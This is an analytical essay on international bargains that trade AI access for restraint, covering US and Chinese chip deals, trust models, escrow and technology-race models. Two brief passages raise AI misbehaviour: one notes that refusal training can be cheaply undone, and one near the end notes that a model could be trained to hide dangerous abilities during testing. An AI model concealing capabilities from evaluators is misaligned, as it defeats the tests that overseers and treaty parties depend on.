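| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in 2025 | Shared technology and capacity-building | Influence over AI governance | None set as a condition in the proposal |
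| UN capacity-building | Training, data and compute | No direct return | None |

The United States came closest to a general exchange of chips for commitments in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days. Its AI diffusion rule would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips over roughly three years. A government could double its limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. The rule was meant to keep chips and model weights away from China and other adversaries, and it would not have required buyers to limit what they trained. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply, and turned to deals with individual countries.

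That month it agreed with the Emirates on a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Preliminary terms reportedly allowed the Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies. The country promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own and to tighten its rules against chips being diverted. In November the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, about a third of G42's proposed yearly share, and the same number for Humain, a Saudi company. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

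Under these deals, Washington can approve chips in batches and stop if any are diverted. It could also attach safety conditions to the licences, such as testing large models before release, but the conditions published so far protect American technology from theft and from China. An earlier private deal went slightly further. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement, developed with both governments, on the secure and responsible development of AI. The agreement shows that a chip buyer will accept some rules on conduct, but its full terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

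The exports programme is more openly about market share. In a July 2025 order, President Trump told agencies to help American companies sell complete AI packages abroad, so that countries would depend less on technology from America's adversaries. Dennis and colleagues had already noted that the US Export-Import Bank could use its loans in this way, but the bank had authorised less than $8 million for purchases of AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. The programme may benefit both buyers, who get financing, and American companies, which get customers, but it improves safety only if the American packages happen to be safer than the alternatives.

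Pax Silica includes some of the members O'Keefe wanted. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the countries that signed its declaration with the United States in December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The non-binding declaration covers minerals, energy, chip manufacturing and the protection of sensitive technology, but omits the domestic safety rules that were the first of O'Keefe's three commitments. A coalition that already coordinates on chips could add such rules later, but its members joined for secure supplies and investment, and some might object to new conditions.

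China presents its offer as an alternative to such clubs. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 made shared benefits a basic principle and included help with infrastructure and access to AI products for poorer countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's plans also mention safety and risk assessment, but Li did not make help depend on them. China stands to gain support for its approach to AI governance and customers for its companies. The offer also gives a better alternative to any country that finds American terms too demanding.

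The United States made a similar appeal in 2024 with the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which pledged $100 million for access and training in developing countries. France's national AI commission had more ambitious plans for the February 2025 summit in Paris. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the commission wanted a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries, and a world organisation to set binding standards. This would have put money and standards in the same negotiation, as a bargain requires. The summit produced a foundation for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million, but no binding standards.

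For the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* listed benefit-sharing mechanisms that India could implement, and linked wider access with non-proliferation. The summit's declaration was voluntary.

At that summit the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, it would give each about $22 million, less than a third of the estimated cost of the compute for GPT-4. That could pay for useful training and some shared computing, but it would not buy a government's agreement to give up anything it valued, and no such concession would be required. UN members have also set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance,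 which Dennis and colleagues had suggested as a forum for negotiating benefit-sharing. Every country can take part in the dialogue, including those with no chips to sell, but it cannot bind any of them.

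## Whether an AI bargain would hold

A state that gives up its own AI programme takes the loss early, while the benefits it gets in return may take years to arrive. In an invented example, the state loses 30 units by giving up its programme, and the leading AI power gains 50 from that restraint. Each unit of benefit the leader shares reduces its own gain by one unit. The surplus is 20, so if the two sides trusted each other completely, a promise of 40 units would leave each 10 better off.

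But the state may not trust the leader. If it thinks the leader will keep its promise with probability *q*, and expects to receive nothing if the promise is broken, a promise of *P* is worth *qP* to it. The state therefore needs a promise of at least 30/*q*. The leader will promise no more than 50, so a deal requires *q* to be at least 30/50, or 0.6.

| Chance the state gives the promise (*q*) | Smallest promise it will accept | Left for the leader |
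|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | No deal |

The leader in this example intends to keep its word, so it counts everything it promises as a loss. A leader that planned to cheat could promise 600 as easily as 60. The state therefore cannot take a generous offer as a sign of good faith, and a very generous one might make it more suspicious.

Some benefits also make the deal harder to reach. If the leader shares chips or training methods that raise the value of the state's own programme from 30 to 45, the state gives up 45 by staying out of the race. It then needs a promise of at least 45/*q*, and *q* must be at least 0.9.

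The leader may also doubt that the state will hold back. If it puts the probability of restraint at *r*, and would not detect cheating in time to stop paying, the state's promise is worth only 50*r* to it. A deal then requires *q* × *r* to be at least 0.6. If each side gives the other a 75 per cent chance of keeping its word, they will fail to agree, because 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56. If the shared technology has raised the value of the programme to 45, each side must be about 95 per cent confident in the other.

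### Ways to make the promise believable

Delivering the benefits in stages reduces what either side can lose. The two sides could divide the deal into ten steps, with the state giving up 3 and receiving 4 at each. If the leader stopped delivering, the state would lose at most 3 instead of 30. Instalments worked this way in the ozone treaty, but reopening a closed factory line is easier than reviving an AI programme that has fallen years behind. As the state's threat to restart its programme weakens, the leader has less reason to deliver the remaining benefits.

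The leader could also put assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep them if the leader broke its promise. If cheating would save the leader 40, a deposit of more than 40 removes the incentive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers escrow for a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It identifies three difficulties, which also apply to a promise to share benefits. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, the leader can wait until then and cheat the next day. A deposit large enough to deter cheating may be politically impossible, and AI-driven growth could later make even a huge sum trivial. A powerful enough leader might also take the deposit back by force.

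Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely as a deposit, since the leader would still have use of them, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its word. The leader would have to keep adding new chips as the old ones lost value, and the host would have to be willing to act against a much stronger country.

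With shared control, the state would rely less on the leader's later generosity. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* proposes a joint AI programme under multilateral oversight. However, a government hosting the data centres could seize them and, if it had the right engineers, continue the programme alone. Members could reduce this risk by keeping its essential parts in different countries, but then any of those countries could halt the work.

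Outside inspectors can check deliveries fairly easily, but restraint is much harder to verify. Patell and Guest say a rival would need proof both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that no secret ones exist. Proof that a known system is harmless can also go out of date, because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that intrusive monitoring can expose secrets a government wants to protect.

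Even good inspectors might catch a breach too late. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies chips that could themselves enforce an agreement's rules, warns that an agreement relying on verification alone becomes unstable if a short breach could win a decisive advantage. If checks are nearly continuous, a cheater would have to gain that advantage very quickly, perhaps within hours.

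The leader could avoid the problem of trust by delivering benefits that it cannot withdraw. Once a state has a set of model weights, it no longer needs to trust the leader's promises about them. But weights could also raise the value of the state's own programme to 45, and the leader can't take them back if the state cheats. Vaccine factories or water systems would be safer, since they are hard to remove and of little use for building advanced AI.

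*Treaty-Following AI* suggests a more speculative way to make future benefits hard to withdraw. Governments would use AI agents that follow instructions except when this would break a designated treaty. If such agents ran much of a government, they might refuse an order to stop sharing benefits. But developers cannot yet make AI systems obey such limits reliably, and the other parties to the treaty would need to know that the government had not switched to agents that would carry out the order.

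The leader can end API access as soon as the state breaks the agreement, which makes the leader more confident about sharing. But it can also end access for any other reason, which makes the state less confident about giving up its programme. The state becomes more vulnerable the more it uses the service. Suppose access is worth 10 a year, but hospitals and tax offices come to depend on it and a sudden cut-off would cost 25. The leader could then demand new concessions worth far more than the service. A long notice period and a second supplier would limit this power, but would also make it harder for the leader to punish cheating.

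### What a decisive lead would change

Most of these remedies work only while the leader has something to lose. Patell and Guest examine what would happen if the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. A deposit of 60 would deter a leader that stood to gain 40 by cheating, but not one that stood to gain 1,000.

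Governments often try to show good intentions by making a sacrifice that an insincere government would avoid. Patell and Guest argue that this fails when the leading country could gain dominance. An aggressive leading country would gladly make the same sacrifice to keep its rivals calm until it was too strong to stop, and it has even more to gain from waiting than a peaceful one. Public pledges are also weak, because voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries may no longer be able to. Even a sincere government can lose office, and its successor can abandon the agreement, as the United States did when it left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

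A decisive lead could, however, make some promises easier to keep. If AI made the leader's economy ten times larger, a fixed payment would take up a tenth of the share of that economy that it does now. The leader might keep paying to protect its reputation, or because stopping would save so little. But a promise to let another country veto its AI projects would become harder to keep, since the veto could block much more. The leader is therefore probably more likely to break a promise to share control than a promise to pay a fixed sum, although a state that receives money from an all-powerful leader still relies on its goodwill.

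Such a lead is also far from certain. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt whether it is possible, whether the United States is about to gain it, and whether the United States would abuse it. If the lead were temporary, the promise would have to hold only until others caught up. In the invented example, if the state sees a 20 per cent chance that the leader will gain a decisive lead and then break its promise, *q* can be no higher than 0.8. That is enough for the original deal, which needs 0.6, but not for the one in which shared technology raises the requirement to 0.9.

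### When sharing technology intensifies a race

Sharing can affect how recklessly states behave even if they never reach an agreement. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. Every round has four steps:

1. Both states see how much each of them knows.
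2. At the same moment, each decides whether to use the technology and how powerful a version to use, up to its own level of knowledge.
3. The state with the more powerful version acts first, or a coin toss decides. It may win, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If it achieves nothing, the other state's attempt goes ahead.
4. If the race is still open, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next round.

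In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state takes a larger risk when it uses the most powerful version of the technology it can build than when it uses one a level below. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Each state's payoff falls by 1 in a disaster and by *e* if it loses the race. This second loss, which they call enmity, ranges from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 if a state considers its rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster. They assume that states respond only to current levels of knowledge, not to the other side's past behavior, and they study the least dangerous outcome that the model allows.

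The pressure to take risks is easiest to calculate when both states are at level 2. If both wait until one masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is *e*/2, where *e* is how bad losing is relative to a disaster. If using the safer version would end the race with probability *p*, including a probability *d* of disaster, then using it reduces the expected loss from waiting by *pe*/2 but adds an expected loss of *d*. A state will therefore wait only if *pe* is no more than 2*d*. If *p* is 12 per cent and *d* is 1 per cent, it will wait only if it considers losing at most a sixth as bad as a disaster.

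Above that limit, the effect of helping a lagging state depends on *ep*. If *ep* is moderate, a state at level 1 holds back until it reaches level 2, so helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous. If *ep* is high, the state is desperate enough to gamble on its weaker technology while still behind. Helping it then makes the race safer, because with more knowledge it can get the same performance at less risk. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress, and their numerical tests suggest it is more general.

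Sharing safety research can also backfire. In one example from the model, the rivalry is fairly mild (*e* = 0.3). If a state's most powerful version has a 22 per cent risk of disaster each time it is used, both states avoid using theirs, and the model's settings imply that the race ends in disaster about 4 per cent of the time. If safety research cuts that risk to 16 per cent, both states use their most powerful version at every stage, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Further safety improvements would then reduce that chance.

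For AI, this suggests that giving advanced technology to a country far behind could create a new and reckless competitor, while helping a hostile rival that is close behind might make it less reckless. The United States and China look more like the second case. But nobody knows how to measure enmity (*e*) between real governments, and Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model as a general argument for narrowing gaps. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to persuade both sides not to use the riskiest technology.

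### Sharing technology to keep a rival out

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) models a bargain in which the state that is behind does no research, and the leader shares one older discovery with it for each new discovery the leader makes. If either state breaks the deal, both return to the outcome without an agreement, which is usually a race. Research can cause accidents that harm both states, so both gain when only one of them does it.

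Because the gap stays the same size, the trailing state can always threaten to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to share. Cash is less reliable because the gap grows until the trailing state can no longer compete, and the leader then stops paying. The trailing state expects this and plans to restart its research before that point. The leader then plans to stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal can collapse before it begins. Cash can still work when discoveries come slowly.

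This complicates the first example's result. Technology that raises the value of the state's programme to 45 means the state gives up more by holding back, but it also makes the leader's promise more believable, because the state would return as a stronger competitor if the leader broke it. Sharing technology helps only if it raises *q* from the state's original level to at least 0.9.

The gap between the two states may also have to be the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's high-stakes examples, the deal works only when the weaker state is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share. Some deals hold even when the leader cannot see secret research, for example if the final breakthrough is probably far off or accidents would be very damaging.

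However, the weaker state in this model accepts that the leader will make the final breakthrough first, and it receives no new technology afterwards. A government that fears what the leader would do after the breakthrough may not consider years of useful technology enough in return. Stafford and Trager present the nuclear treaty as evidence that such bargains work, but access to technology was probably a weaker reason for joining than they suggest.

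*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic. It finds conditions under which racing is the only stable outcome, even though everyone would be better off if all held back. That result applies to a single round, in which nobody can punish cheating later. Stafford and Trager's deals hold because the rivals expect to interact again, and a decisive lead could remove that expectation.

Inspections can have mixed effects too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that when states learn about each other's abilities, they may compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, sharing this information made races safer, except when a small lead was very likely to decide the winner.

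In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. This gives some support to the idea that a country falling behind would take desperate risks, but the result may not carry over to governments, which have advisers, rival agencies and far more at stake than people playing a game.

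### What countries can get without a deal

A state will not give up anything valuable in exchange for AI it can download. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out that if downloadable models are good enough for most business uses and core military tasks, governments have much less reason to stockpile export-controlled chips.

Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a country offered the latest public model mainly gets a short head start, which the leader must keep renewing with newer models. A head start could be worth a lot in cyber-defence, where attackers may use the newest systems, but much less in a school. Access to models that companies have not released would be a stronger offer. Developers can stop publishing weights, so a country that treats downloadable models as its alternative to a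 deal depends on foreign companies to keep releasing them.

Falling prices have a similar effect. Suppose the cost of a given level of performance falls by 90% a year. A service that costs $10 million this year would cost $1 million next year and $100,000 the year after. A promise to supply today's performance for ten years would be easy to believe because it would cost the leader little to keep, but for the same reason it would be worth little to the recipient.

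Chips remain harder to get, and countries need large numbers of them to serve many users even if the model is free. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the leverage from chips will last. They expect Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking eventually, note that better algorithms can reduce the need for the best chips, and cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China. Smuggled chips probably cost more and come without technical support, so they weaken the leader's leverage without eliminating it.

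Dennis and colleagues argue that deliberate sharing could spread the benefits of AI faster and to more people than markets alone. Companies have little reason to serve villages without electricity or internet access, and some studies suggest that rich countries could gain from AI sooner, widening the gap between countries. There is still a reasonable case that markets make benefit-sharing redundant because, as Dennis and colleagues also note, software spreads more easily than physical technology, and growing populations and rising incomes make developing countries attractive markets.

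This is a good argument for aid, but it does not show that the same benefits would persuade a state to show restraint. If the state in the first example could get 25 of the promised 40 on the market, the deal would add only 15, which is half of what it would need in return for giving up its programme, even if it trusted the leader completely.

### Dependence and coercion

Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI benefit-sharing to keep concentrating power in the United States and China. Other countries have to choose between them as suppliers, and each supplier can use its offers to gain influence, much as donors do with foreign aid. A country that gave up its own AI programme as part of a deal would be especially exposed.

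A country that buys AI services commercially also becomes dependent on its supplier, and a company can raise its prices or leave a market without breaking any treaty. An agreement with a long notice period and a right to use other suppliers could leave the country safer than buying commercially would. This argument is stronger for a country that was never going to build its own advanced models than for one that would have to close its laboratories.

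Wiaterek and Snoeij also want developing countries to find leverage of their own. They point to India, which they describe as the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. In return for access to its customers, India could demand access to advanced models and help developing its own. Few countries have such a large market, but smaller ones could negotiate as a region. These bargains would be over market access, so they would improve safety only if the countries also demanded safety standards.

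Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to push weaker ones into policies that harm them. A country can refuse an offer that leaves its other options alone, but it has much less choice if the leader also penalises refusal. Suppose the leader threatens sanctions that would cost a state 20 unless it gives up a programme worth 30. The state could then accept a payment of 10 for the programme, because refusing would be no better, and end up 20 worse off than before the leader approached it. A signed agreement therefore does not show that both sides gained. Export controls raise this problem when a government restricts chips and then offers them in return for concessions.

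### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars find the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons compelling because nuclear weapons forced governments to rethink their strategies in the face of extreme risk. Horowitz and Kahn object that the two technologies are too different for nuclear controls to serve as a model. AI has uses throughout the economy, and it has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI usually increases gradually as its performance improves.

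A country that gives up advanced AI sacrifices much more than a weapon, and suppliers have less power to cut off its access. But chips are at least partly controllable, and an agreement could still work if losing access caused a damaging delay. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give one country a lasting advantage. AI would then be more like a nuclear weapon, but the leader's promises would also be hardest to believe.

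Hatz points out in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that inspectors can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, but AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent, so it is unclear what a country should give up. One possible answer is an if-then commitment, under which developers can continue until tests find a dangerous ability that the parties have defined in advance.

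Such a commitment could make a deal much easier. If the state lost 12 instead of 30 under a narrower restriction, and the leader still gained 40 of the original 50 in safety, *q* would need to be only 12/40, or 0.3. The commitment would depend on tests that reliably find dangerous abilities before anyone uses them, and a developer might train a model to hide those abilities during testing.

### The data that would test an AI bargain

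Existing deals over chips and AI access could provide useful evidence if governments and companies published more about them. Researchers would need five kinds of data.

| Data | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The full text, including private contracts, and what happens after a breach | A public summary may leave out the strictest terms |
| Access delivered | Dates, numbers of chips, prices, and how soon recipients get new models | An approved export is not yet a working data centre |
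| Use | Who uses the chips or models, for what, and how often | A foreign company may use most of the capacity |
| Compliance | Inspection results, suspected breaches and each side's response | Providers may ignore breaches by an ally |
| Comparison countries | The same information for similar countries without a deal | Countries with deals may have been richer or closer allies already |

Delivery dates are particularly important because AI changes so quickly. A model that arrives six months late may be no better than one the recipient could already download. Researchers should therefore compare each model with what was on the market in the month it arrived, rather than with what was available when the governments signed.

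Researchers should study the provider's failures, such as late deliveries or demands for new concessions, as closely as the recipient's. If they record only the recipient's conduct, they cannot tell whether the state's estimate of *q* was too high.

With so few deals, it will be difficult to judge the effect of their conditions by comparison. If the American diffusion rule had survived, researchers could have compared governments that met its conditions with those that did not. The chip approvals for G42 and Humain were so alike that comparing them would reveal little. It would be better to compare either company's home country with a neighbour that has similar wealth and electricity but no deal, starting with how each country regulated AI before the approvals.
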